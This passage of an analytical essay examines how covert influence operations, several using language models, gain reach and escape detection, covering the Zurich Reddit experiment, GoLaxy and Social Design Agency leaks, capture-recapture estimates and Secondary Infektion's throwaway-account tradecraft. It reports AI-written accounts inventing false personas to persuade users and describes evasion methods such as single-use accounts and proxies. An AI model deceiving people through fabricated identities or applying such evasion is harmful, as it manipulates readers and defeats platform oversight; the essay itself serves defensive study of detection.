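| Views per 100 followers | 25 | 7 | about 4 |

The figures fit OpenAI's view that an account's popularity mattered most, although the larger account also got almost four times as many views per follower. Its followers may have been more active, or people may have shared the tweet more, but six tweets are too few to tell.

ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so the use of AI can't explain why one did so much better than another. With no human-written tweets in the comparison, it's also unclear whether a skilled human writer would have done better than all six. But the comparison does show that a machine-written post can reach a large audience if the right account publishes it.

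Operators need access to an audience, and the usual ways to get it take money or time. Rybar, the Russian brand behind Fish Food, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, but it attracted them under its own name. No Bell's operators seem to have bought at least one Facebook page from a supplier, because their page "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5". Buying a page saves time, but Facebook shows such name changes publicly, which leaves evidence of the purchase.

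Reaching a newspaper's existing audience takes less effort. The operator needs only an article and an editor who will accept it, but that editor is outside the operation and can ask questions. Anyone who had contacted the University of Bergen about Dr Godsin could have become suspicious. Seeking an audience therefore exposes operators to people they don't control, even if the text is perfect.

Some operators may not be trying very hard to find readers. OpenAI thought Trolling Stone seemed designed to give an appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it. A supervisor could more easily check whether the operation had met its daily quota of posts than whether it had changed opinion in Argentina. A language model is useful to operators who are paid by the post because it helps them produce more posts.

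### Operations that ended early

Some operations may also have had low reach because defenders stopped them before they could grow. In May 2024, Zero Zeno, an operation run by the Israeli company STOIC, began generating comments about the Indian election. OpenAI disrupted that activity less than 24 hours later. The comments reached hardly anyone, but this doesn't show how many people they would have reached over the whole campaign.

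The difference can be large if existing followers attract new ones. Suppose a fake news page starts with 100 followers and gains 10% a week. It has about 146 followers after four weeks and about 14,200 after a year. A platform would report that almost nobody followed the page if it removed it in the first month, but would report a modest success if it overlooked the same page until the end of the year. Real pages don't grow so regularly, and most never grow at all, but the example shows why interpreting an operation's reach requires knowing its age.

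Early removal clearly affected some of the published cases. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost many of its accounts within days, according to the Chinese police user. Three of No Bell's Facebook pages had almost no followers, which is unsurprising because they were new when Meta removed them. When a company cites low reach as proof that these operations are harmless, the low reach may be the result of removals by that company or another.

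But removal can't fully explain the low reach. One of the surviving YouTube videos about Takaichi, posted in late October 2025, had at most four views a month later. Bogus Bylines had its personas in print for 15 months, but its social media comments got little response. Spamouflage continued for years, opening new accounts as platforms closed the old ones. It probably lost some followers that way, but with so many attempts, one might expect a few of its posts to have spread widely before platforms removed them.

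The videos that lasted a month are also an unrepresentative sample. Platforms are more likely to notice an account if users see its posts and report them, so these videos may have lasted because so few people watched them. The removed accounts could have been reaching somewhat more people.

An operation can also still find readers after an OpenAI ban. The International Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI exposed the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI's rating describes the institute's reach as of August 2026, and a rating made a year later might differ.

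Platforms have the data to distinguish weak operations from those removed before they could grow. They know when each account was opened, when it was removed and how many people saw its posts each day, so they could compare its growth with that of ordinary accounts of the same age. Threat reports usually give only a total on one date, such as 3,000 followers, and often leave out how long the operators took to reach it.

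## Operations that came to light without being detected

Even if platforms published growth figures for every account they removed, the figures would cover only operations that somebody had noticed. A few operations have instead become public through outside disclosures, such as leaks or confessions. Because nobody had to detect these operations first, they offer a rough check on how much investigators already knew when the disclosure came.

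### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that the researchers wrote before the experiment ended, describes the design. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

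- Generic: the models saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalisation: the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned: the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

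The system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply then appeared after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. These rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they excluded posts that were no longer on the forum. Over the whole experiment, the accounts made 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is 7.7 deltas per 100 comments, lower than the rate in any of the three conditions, presumably because the total includes comments on deleted posts.

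The comparison with humans may also be unfair. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points out that the planned prompts allowed the models to make up a persona and past experiences. Accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Anyone free to invent a life story might win more arguments than people who stick to the truth, with or without AI. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the posters could themselves have been bots.

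The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some users may have had suspicions and kept quiet, because the forum's rules apparently discourage such accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they explained that users could discuss these particular fake accounts without breaking Rule 3.

The moderators had not noticed the experiment either. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), they learned of it from a message the researchers sent them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and they told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the moderators did not know about the work ahead of time, "and neither did we". Reddit found out only after the experiment was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers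 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but did not block publication. After further protest the researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders cannot check the full analysis, only the comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release.

### Why removing 21 accounts did not expose the experiment

Reddit did act against most of the researchers' 34 original accounts. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks. Shadowbanned users can still post, but nobody else sees their posts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* attributes the bans to automated spam filters.

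A spam filter can assess each account separately. It may flag an account that is new, posts too quickly or uses a suspicious connection, and it can hide the account without anyone checking who owns it or what else they run. Reddit's 21 bans disrupted most of the accounts, but they would have looked like unrelated cases of spam, and Reddit did not detect the operation that connected them.

Lee later said that Reddit had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Reddit had detected 21 of them, but not the experiment they were part of. Alpert and Adams ask why Reddit took no action against the other 13. The simplest explanation is that the filters had not flagged them and nobody had connected them to the 21.

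Filters that work this way are a poor defence against an operator who can open more accounts. If each new account independently has a 21 in 34 chance of removal, or about 62%, an operator who opens five accounts has a 91% chance of keeping at least one, and an operator who opens 34 can expect to keep 13. In practice the chances are not independent, since a filter that catches one account may catch others with the same flaw. But the operator can also see which accounts survive and copy them.

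The surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, in a forum that averaged 7,000 a day. At that pace, one person could read every comment before it was posted, and would have caught the kind of refusal that exposed fox8.

The researchers didn't need to promote a cause. Their accounts argued against whatever opinion a user had posted, so they had no common message. They also rarely commented in the same thread. The released archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. A platform that searched for shared links, copied text or accounts that supported one another would have found very little. A campaign to discredit a politician would be easier to find because it would have to keep returning to the same subject.

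A later study by Jaidka and Ahmed found common patterns in the released comments. They used a language model to classify the comments by style of argument. About 75% cited an outside source such as a law or a study, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% contained disagreement or correction. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed call this difference the "discursive signature" of the accounts, though they have not yet compared the accounts' comments with human comments from the same threads.

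If only one human comment in 20 both cited a source and claimed personal experience, a search by Reddit for that signature would still have returned 350 human comments a day, against at most 15 from the experiment. Averaging over all of an account's comments would work better, since most of the surviving accounts probably made more than 100. But Jaidka and Ahmed started with a list of the accounts, and Reddit would have had to find the pattern without one.

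### GoLaxy: a leak about a company that spies were watching

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University's national security institute, a link to a set of Chinese documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he ran them through a language model and realised they were a leak. The 399 pages came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

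In leaked documents, GoLaxy claimed to have a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that could follow political debates, pick out individuals and write material to influence them. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) adds that the company planned to publish through hundreds of automated accounts controlled from one dashboard. Its staff admitted that building convincing accounts without alerting the platforms was a bottleneck. Their costly solution was to give each person one device and one cluster of accounts.

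The leak is much better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it did. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so many predate current AI models. The documents describe work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and an apparently ineffective attempt to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies through fake Facebook accounts. GoLaxy denies running a bot network and calls the reporting misinformation.

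Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, went through the files and could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company. GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. This was an operator mistake, but nobody could have recognised it without the engineers' names. One of the four accounts was still active when Doublethink Lab published its findings. GoLaxy had promised hundreds of accounts. Platforms may have removed the rest long before, the accounts may have been well hidden, or GoLaxy may have exaggerated to win customers.

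American intelligence agencies knew about GoLaxy before the public did. Former officials told The New York Times that the agencies had been watching the company for signs of interference in American politics and had seen none, but had information confirming that it worked for Chinese security services. Intelligence agencies publish little of what they find, so a list compiled from threat reports will miss much of what they know.

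### The Social Design Agency and Tenet Media

Researchers knew far more about the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company whose internal files leaked in 2024. It ran the Doppelganger campaign, which CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) notes researchers had followed since it began in 2022. OpenAI had reported Doppelganger's use of ChatGPT months before the leak. The files added an inside view of how the agency exploited Meta's advertising system.

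More of the agency's files leaked later. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan called Project 2026 to create an alternative set of information sources, partly to influence the answers that AI chatbots give. Baker and Bengani reviewed 73 files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, which include proposals for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and phony think tanks. The agency was already well known by then, and the United States, Britain and the European Union had all imposed sanctions on it, but these plans still reached the public through a leak.

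In September 2024, in a case that did not depend on AI, the US Department of Justice charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee. Journalists quickly identified the company as Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known American political commentators. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme used a fictitious investor to help hide the source of the money from some of the commentators.

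Tenet's channel was still on YouTube when the charges became public. The commentators appeared under their own names and had real audiences, so comparing accounts would have revealed nothing fake. The deception was in the payments, and while prosecutors can obtain bank records and private messages, a platform mostly sees the videos.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method can be applied to any two lists drawn from the same population.

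For influence operations, one list could contain those that detectors found and the other those exposed by leaks, prosecutions and confessions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first list has 40 operations, the second has 10, and 8 are on both. Detectors then found 8 of the 10 disclosed operations, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all operations, the total is 40 × 10 / 8 = 50, and 8 operations would be missing from both lists.

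Now suppose the overlap is 2. Detectors then found only 20% of the disclosed operations, so the estimate is 40 × 10 / 2 = 200. The detectors' list contains the same 40 operations in both examples, so we could not tell from that list alone which case we were in.

Ten disclosures are too few to give a precise estimate. If detectors had found 8 of the 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 44% to 97%, so the total number of operations could be from 41 to 90. If they had found 2, the total could be from about 70 to 1,600. If they had found none, the formula would divide by zero.

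The method also assumes that an operation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Carelessness makes this doubtful. A badly run company may let its accounts post refusals and also let its staff walk out with the files. Here is an invented world with 500 operations, in which careless operations are likelier to end up on both lists:

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
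| Operations | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Detected | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Disclosed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 12 | 1 | 13 |

An analyst who saw only the totals would calculate 80 × 40 / 13, or about 246, which is less than half the true number. Careless operations make up most of the overlap and make the detectors look better than they are. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answers, 100 and 400, but the estimate of 400 would depend on a single operation that happened to be on both lists.

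### Problems with the real lists

Detecting an operation can also make a leak more likely. Once Doppelganger was famous, journalists had a reason to look for sources inside the Social Design Agency, and an unhappy employee there knew that somebody would want the files. This increases the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimate too low. Counting an operation as detected when investigators found it by reading the leak, as Doublethink Lab found the four GoLaxy accounts, has the same effect. But if detectors shut an operation down early, it may never employ enough people for one of them to leak anything, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

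Leaks, prosecutions and confessions expose different kinds of operations. A leak needs an insider with access to the files. Prosecutors need a crime, and usually some money or people within their reach. The Zurich researchers confessed because disclosure was part of their study, and no intelligence service has a similar rule. An operation run by one discreet person in a country that won't prosecute is unlikely to come to light in any of these ways, and if it is also hard to detect, it will probably remain unknown.

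Leaked files usually describe a company, while threat reports describe networks of accounts, so it isn't clear what to count. If the unit is the company, the Social Design Agency appears in both. If the unit is the project, Doppelganger appears in both, but some of the later proposals may not, and others may never have become operations.

Someone who ignored these problems could still estimate the total number of operations. Suppose the disclosed operations are the Zurich experiment, GoLaxy, the Social Design Agency and Tenet Media. Only the Social Design Agency's campaign was also among OpenAI's 30 covert influence operations, so the estimate is 30 × 4 / 1 = 120. Meta had also detected that campaign, and using its total of more than 200 networks instead of OpenAI's 30 gives at least 800. Counting GoLaxy as detected, because American spies were watching it, would halve both estimates unless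 one also added the other operations the spies had detected, which are secret.

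## What a record of detected cases can show about undetected ones

Leaks and prosecutions give only very rough estimates of how many operations go undetected, so most judgements about them start from the known cases. Some people note that defenders caught the known operations before they reached many readers, and expect defences to keep working. Others note how careless some of the operators were, and conclude that careful ones go undetected.

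### The reassuring argument

Written out in full, the optimists' reasoning has three premises:

1. Defenders caught the known operations, and few people saw what those operations published.
2. The unknown operations resemble the known ones.
3. Future campaigns will resemble both.

Therefore, existing defences will probably hold.

Few writers defend all of this, and the claim about unknown operations usually goes unstated. OpenAI came close to stating it in May 2024, when it generalized from five cases, none rated above Category 2, that AI does not change the people who run influence operations. Ben Nimmo later told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, that he was seeing "evolution rather than revolution". He said operators were adding AI to their existing routines, and a convincing article still reached nobody without a distribution network. The Knight First Amendment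 Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* also argues that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated but mostly found an increase in speed and scale.

*Don't panic yet*, a 2025 essay by Simon and Altay, reaches a similar conclusion about elections, but much of its evidence comes from experiments on open political campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments in American general elections estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal impact.

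The experimenters knew who had been contacted and didn't have to detect any campaigns, so this evidence doesn't depend on what the unknown operations are like. That makes it a better reason for calm than the low readership of operations that defenders caught. But it concerns whether campaigns work, not whether anyone would detect them. It also mostly concerns open persuasion, and people may be less wary of a stranger in a forum than of a political advert. The University of Zurich's fake accounts changed some people's minds, though in a forum where people had asked for counter-arguments.

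### The opposite argument

The pessimists' reasoning also has three premises:

1. Defenders caught the known operations because the operators were careless.
2. Careful operators do not leave the evidence that gave the careless ones away.
3. Defenders have no other reliable way to find careful operators.

Therefore, careful operations escape, and the known cases make defences look better than they are.

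Yang and Menczer suggested something like this when they called fox8 the likely tip of an iceberg. Menczer also co-wrote a broader warning, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). It describes a "swarm" as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal in varied language, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents with realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting times could avoid the similarities that detectors look for.

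They agree with the optimists about much of the past. They cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But they think the campaign was limited partly by the cost and slowness of human staff, and that AI could remove those limits. So they mainly dispute the premise that future campaigns will resemble past ones. They also present the harms as conditional, and think better detection could make manipulation more expensive.

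The claim that carelessness explains detection is hard to support, because OpenAI mostly does not say what led it to an operation. The claim fits the fox8 botnet well, but that is only one case.

### Do the unknown operations resemble the known ones?

Carelessness makes an operation easier to catch, so careless operations will be over-represented among the known cases. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we can see differ from those we cannot. Its size depends on how much harder careful operations are to catch:

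careful ÷ careless among known cases = careful ÷ careless among all cases × (chance of catching a careful one ÷ chance of catching a careless one)

Suppose defenders have caught 48 careless operations and 2 careful ones, and that they catch half of all careless operations. About 96 careless operations must then have run. The number of careful ones could be almost anything:

| Chance of catching a careful operation | Careful operations that ran | Careful share of all operations |
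| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 2% | 100 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 81% |

The same 50 known cases fit every row. To choose between the rows, we would need to know the chance of catching a careful operation, which we can't work out from the number caught alone.

Studying the known cases more thoroughly doesn't solve this either. *Five myths about influence operations* tested five common beliefs using 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns, and compared five of the campaigns with similar ordinary users. It weakened or refuted all five beliefs. The study rightly limits its conclusions to those campaigns, since all seven had already been publicly linked to governments. An undetected campaign could work quite differently. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of networks that spread malware, similarly warns that its findings may not apply to networks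 nobody tried to take down.

The best evidence that undetected operations resemble detected ones is that unrelated operators often use the same methods. Graphika studied covert pro-Western campaigns and found fake faces, sham news outlets, hashtag campaigns and petitions, all of which other operators had used before. If governments that oppose each other arrive at the same methods, perhaps undetected operators have too. But Twitter and Meta had identified the accounts Graphika studied, and they may have found them by looking for methods they already knew.

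Pessimists who argue that defenders catch only careless operations can also make this true by definition. Once investigators have caught an operation, they can read thousands of its posts and will almost certainly find a mistake. If any mistake makes an operation careless, almost every detected operation will count as careless. A fair test would have to judge how careful an operation was without using whatever led to its detection.

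Undetected operations may have even smaller audiences than detected ones, because operations with no readers may be the most likely to go unnoticed. But early removal keeps the audiences of detected operations small, so undetected ones could instead have larger audiences. We don't know which effect is stronger.

### Ten campaigns that nobody saw

A capable campaign here means an influence operation that makes few mistakes and does not need to act quickly. If ten capable campaigns ran and defenders had a 2% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. If defenders had a 50% chance of catching each, it would be about 0.1%.

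If capable campaigns exist, detecting none of them would be very surprising if detection were good, but quite normal if it were poor. We can therefore infer little from their absence from the record unless we know the detection rate, which the published cases do not give.

The calculation also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. They may not be, since platforms use similar methods and could miss the same kinds of campaign. In the extreme case, where one method catches either all ten campaigns or none, a 50% detection rate would leave a 50% chance of detecting none of them.

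The lack of capable campaigns in the record is evidence against their existence, never evidence that they exist and hide well. It is weak evidence if detection is poor and strong evidence if detection is good. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that ten capable campaigns ran and that none did, then learns that defenders have found none. Assuming each campaign's detection is independent of the others', her estimate of the chance that the ten ran should fall from 50% to about 45% if the detection rate is 2%, and to about 0.1% if it is 50%.

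A pessimist therefore needs some other reason to think the campaigns exist, and the fact that someone could build them isn't enough. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of a swarm, such as memory and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

There is too little data to be confident that AI is either harmless or disastrous for elections. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, describe how their team at New York University tried to collect examples of AI in political communications around the 2024 American election. They searched Meta's and Google's advert libraries by hand because the platforms did not include AI labels in the data researchers could download. They ended up with 71 examples, and concluded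 that declaring AI harmless was as rash as predicting disaster had been.

### Software flaws that attackers find first

Security researchers have the same difficulty with zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. They mostly cannot see the attacks that succeed, and Stone (2021), in *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation*, calls each detected case "the failure case for attackers".

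Stone (2020), of Google's Project Zero, reviewed the 20 zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2019. More than half were in Microsoft products and only three were in mobile phone software. Stone did not conclude that phones were safe. Methods of breaking into phones sold for at least twice as much as equivalent methods for desktop computers, so there was evidently a market for them. Employers were also advertising for people who could attack systems in which nobody had detected a zero-day that year.

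Prices and job adverts are useful evidence because they exist whether or not anyone detects an attack. There is some similar evidence for influence operations, such as GoLaxy's sales documents and the Fish Food user's proposals for campaigns in Africa, but these show only what people hoped to sell.

The number of detected zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) attributes the rise mainly to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 would probably have been left out of the count if Apple and Google's Android team had not started disclosing which flaws attackers were already exploiting. A rise in reported influence operations could likewise mean that companies are looking harder or publishing more.

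Only two of the 58 struck Stone as novel. She took this to mean that attackers could still succeed with old techniques. But two years earlier, she had suggested that familiar techniques might dominate the data because researchers were better at detecting them. Both explanations could also apply to the familiar tactics in threat reports.

More years of data have not removed this ambiguity. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, less than a tenth of them in web browsers. They thought both that browsers had become harder to attack and that attackers had become better at hiding.

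Zero-day researchers have nevertheless found ways to study what defenders missed, such as searching old records. USENIX's *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes how researchers searched antivirus data for earlier appearances of files known to exploit particular flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. A typical attack had lasted 312 days. Platforms could similarly search their old logs for the habits of newly discovered operators, though they would still miss operators whose habits nobody has learned.

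Another way to learn about undetected cases is to get data from the attackers' side. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private collection of exploits, including some for flaws the public still did not know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the average life expectancy of an exploit in the collection was 6.9 years, although the collection was small and may have been unusual. The equivalent for influence operations would be a complete list of a commercial firm's campaigns, including those nobody caught.

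### Why defenders might still catch careful operations

Optimists have some good replies to the selection effect, and one Russian operation helps test them. Graphika's *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) describes an operation that began in January 2014 and was still running in early 2020. The operation spread false stories, often based on forged documents, to set Western countries against each other. The operators typically opened an account, posted one article and abandoned the account, all in less than an hour. Several platforms told Graphika that the operators had consistently hidden their traces well.

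One reply is that any large organisation makes mistakes, however skilled its staff. Even Secondary Infektion's forgers apparently forgot to change the headline when they put invented text into a screenshot of a blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt. The headline came from a post about Syria.

A mistake exposes an operation only if someone notices it. Suppose an operation publishes 10,000 posts, about ten of which contain a revealing error. If defenders notice one such error in 100, they have about a 10% chance of noticing at least one of the ten. If the operators use a program that removes nine errors out of ten before publication, the chance falls to about 1%. Outsiders can't understand some errors until they have leaked information to explain them, as with the GoLaxy engineers who followed the company's fake accounts.

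To assess this reply, we would need to know how often operators make mistakes and how often anyone notices them. Those rates would have to come from operations that became public by means other than such mistakes, such as a leak. We can't use the rate for fox8, because Yang and Menczer found the botnet through its mistakes.

Another reply is that a single slip can expose a whole network. In May 2019, Facebook found a small cluster of Secondary Infektion's accounts. Other investigators worked outwards from these, and by May 2020 Graphika had found over 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms and forums. But the work was slow, because most accounts had posted only one article and so seldom led investigators to others. Nimmo and colleagues thought nobody would ever find all the articles. Without a full list of an operation's accounts, we can't tell how much of it an investigation has uncovered.

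Optimists can also argue that an operation becomes easier to catch as it finds an audience. Goldstein (2024), in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, points out that going viral and staying hidden are often competing goals. His example is an Indian network on Facebook that let only "friends" see its posts, which helped hide them but limited their spread. Secondary Infektion gave up far more reach. Every new account started with no followers, and almost none of its posts got any measurable response. Its one real success was leaking apparently genuine British-American trade documents before Britain's 2019 election, and Graphika exposed its role in the leak.

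Ordinary users and moderators can provide some of the scrutiny. Graphika's *Ordinary Outrage* describes a network that posted AI-generated comments in Telegram channels, where users complained about bots and administrators deleted posts or banned accounts.

However, someone who spots one bot may not know who runs it or what other accounts belong to the same network. Tenet Media and the Zurich accounts both had real audiences, but prosecutors exposed Tenet Media, and the Zurich researchers disclosed their own accounts. Platforms could test how much protection scrutiny provides by checking whether operations with more views were found sooner. They would have to include operations they had missed and learned about from others.

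Facebook found Secondary Infektion, a careful operation, after more than five years, so the chance of catching one is not zero. But we don't know whether it was one of two such operations or one of 200. The operators kept posting after the discovery, though less often, and by 2020 nobody had established which Russian organisation they worked for.

Practice on clumsy operations may help investigators catch careful ones. In 2024 Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, defended the work of exposing clumsy operations. "You're not going to catch the really sophisticated actors if you don't start there," she said, according to The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. Secondary Infektion offers some support, because several teams learned its habits after May 2019 and exposed more of its stories within a year. But they were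 looking for an operation they already knew. Mulligan's argument would be stronger if practice on clumsy operators had helped investigators find a careful one they had never seen.

Detection can also take so long that the record undercounts operations from recent years. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* notes that a group of allied countries seized the domains of an AI-assisted Russian operation two years after work on it began. If a careful operation started using ChatGPT in early 2023 and took as long to find as Secondary Infektion, it would be discovered around mid-2028.

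## Careful and patient campaigns

Secondary Infektion's operators were competent, at least at hiding their accounts, in that they made few revealing slips per post, login or email. They were also patient, meaning they were willing to accept slow results.

Careful operations are not always patient, and the reverse is also true. The University of Zurich researchers checked their AI-written comments before posting them, but finished within about four months. The people behind the International Burke Institute seem to have been patient but careless. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the institute's website stayed empty for months, and that its listed experts included scholars who had died before the institute existed.

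### How slips add up

Suppose that every action an operation takes has the same small chance, p, of revealing something, and that one slip doesn't make another more likely. The chance of getting through n actions without a slip is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one slip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 actions, this gives:

| Slip rate (p) | Expected slips | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
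| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Even a careful operator who makes a mistake in only one post per 1,000 will almost certainly make at least one in 10,000 posts. At fox8's minimum rate of one mistake per 200 tweets, at least one mistake becomes more likely than not within the first 140 tweets.

The assumption that slips are independent fits human error better than software error. A program with a faulty filter can make the same slip from every account at once, so an automated operation might run for a year without a slip and then make hundreds in an afternoon.

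An operation that makes one slip per 1,000 posts will make about ten slips in 10,000 posts, whether it publishes them over ten weeks or ten years. Publishing more slowly does lower the chance that anyone connects the slips.

If an investigator connects two slips only when they happen within 30 days of each other, ten slips in ten weeks will always include at least one such pair. If the ten slips fall at random over ten years, the chance that any two are within 30 days of each other is about 54%. The chance that any two are within a week is about 16%. Patience therefore helps the operator less than one might expect, because ten slips make 45 pairs and only one pair has to be close. It helps even less against a platform that keeps and searches its old records, which can connect slips that are years apart.

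A long campaign also has more time to be exposed in other ways. If an operation has a 5% chance each year of a leak or a defection, it has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. Defenders can also develop new detection methods and apply them to old posts. Patience is probably most useful to operators who spend the extra time checking their work, because checking makes mistakes less frequent.

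### Secondary Infektion's throwaway accounts

Secondary Infektion's operators rarely slipped because they used each account so briefly that they had almost no chance to. One Reddit account published a story based on an apparently forged letter less than 14 minutes after it was opened, and never posted again. An account on a German forum about China lasted seven minutes. Graphika's *The Techniques* reports that the operators also connected through proxy servers, registered with internet-based phone numbers and disguised their language settings.

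The operators used several such accounts to spread each story. Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Operation "Secondary Infektion"*, traced one story that began on 1 August 2018. A new account on FunnyJunk, a meme-sharing site, posted a fake tweet in which US senator Marco Rubio accused British intelligence of planning to use deepfakes to help the Democrats. The next day, one of the operation's Facebook accounts shared it in three groups. The day after that, an article about the tweet appeared simultaneously on four websites based in Germany, the United States, Pakistan and Australia.

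The operators were much less careful with the forgeries. A letter supposedly from Spain's foreign minister misspelled his name. Another was signed "Jan-Olof Lindt", but the head of the Swedish defence agency was actually named Lind. Readers can tell from a misspelled signature that a letter is fake, but not who forged it or where the forger's other accounts are, which is the information the operators' precautions protected.

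The discovery in May 2019 was small. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, announced that the company had removed 16 Facebook accounts, four pages and one Instagram account. About 1,100 accounts followed the pages. He credited internal investigations into suspected Russian networks but did not say what had drawn the investigators to these accounts.

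At least some of the accounts Facebook found had lasted longer than an hour. Three of the accounts impersonated real people who worked in or around parliaments, and copied their posts about sport and restaurants. Facebook also linked the operation to the "Blue Man", a Russian-language blogger persona that the operators had maintained since January 2014. Facebook may have found the operation through the accounts that the operators kept, and the throwaway accounts alone might have gone unnoticed for longer.

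Shortly before removing the accounts, Facebook gave their names to the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a team at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Starting from these names, Aleksejeva and colleagues found posts on more than 30 other platforms. One of their most common clues was an account that had been opened, used once and abandoned on the same day. This was not enough by itself, since many ordinary people open an account to ask one question and never return. It was stronger evidence when the account had also posted forged diplomatic letters with grammatical errors typical of Russian speakers, which few ordinary users would do.

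The single-use accounts that slowed investigators therefore also made the operators' work easier to recognise on a new site. Analysts at Recorded Future (2021) had noticed the same habit in a set of forgeries they called Operation Pinball. The operators could have avoided this trace only by keeping their accounts longer, which would have left a history for investigators to study.

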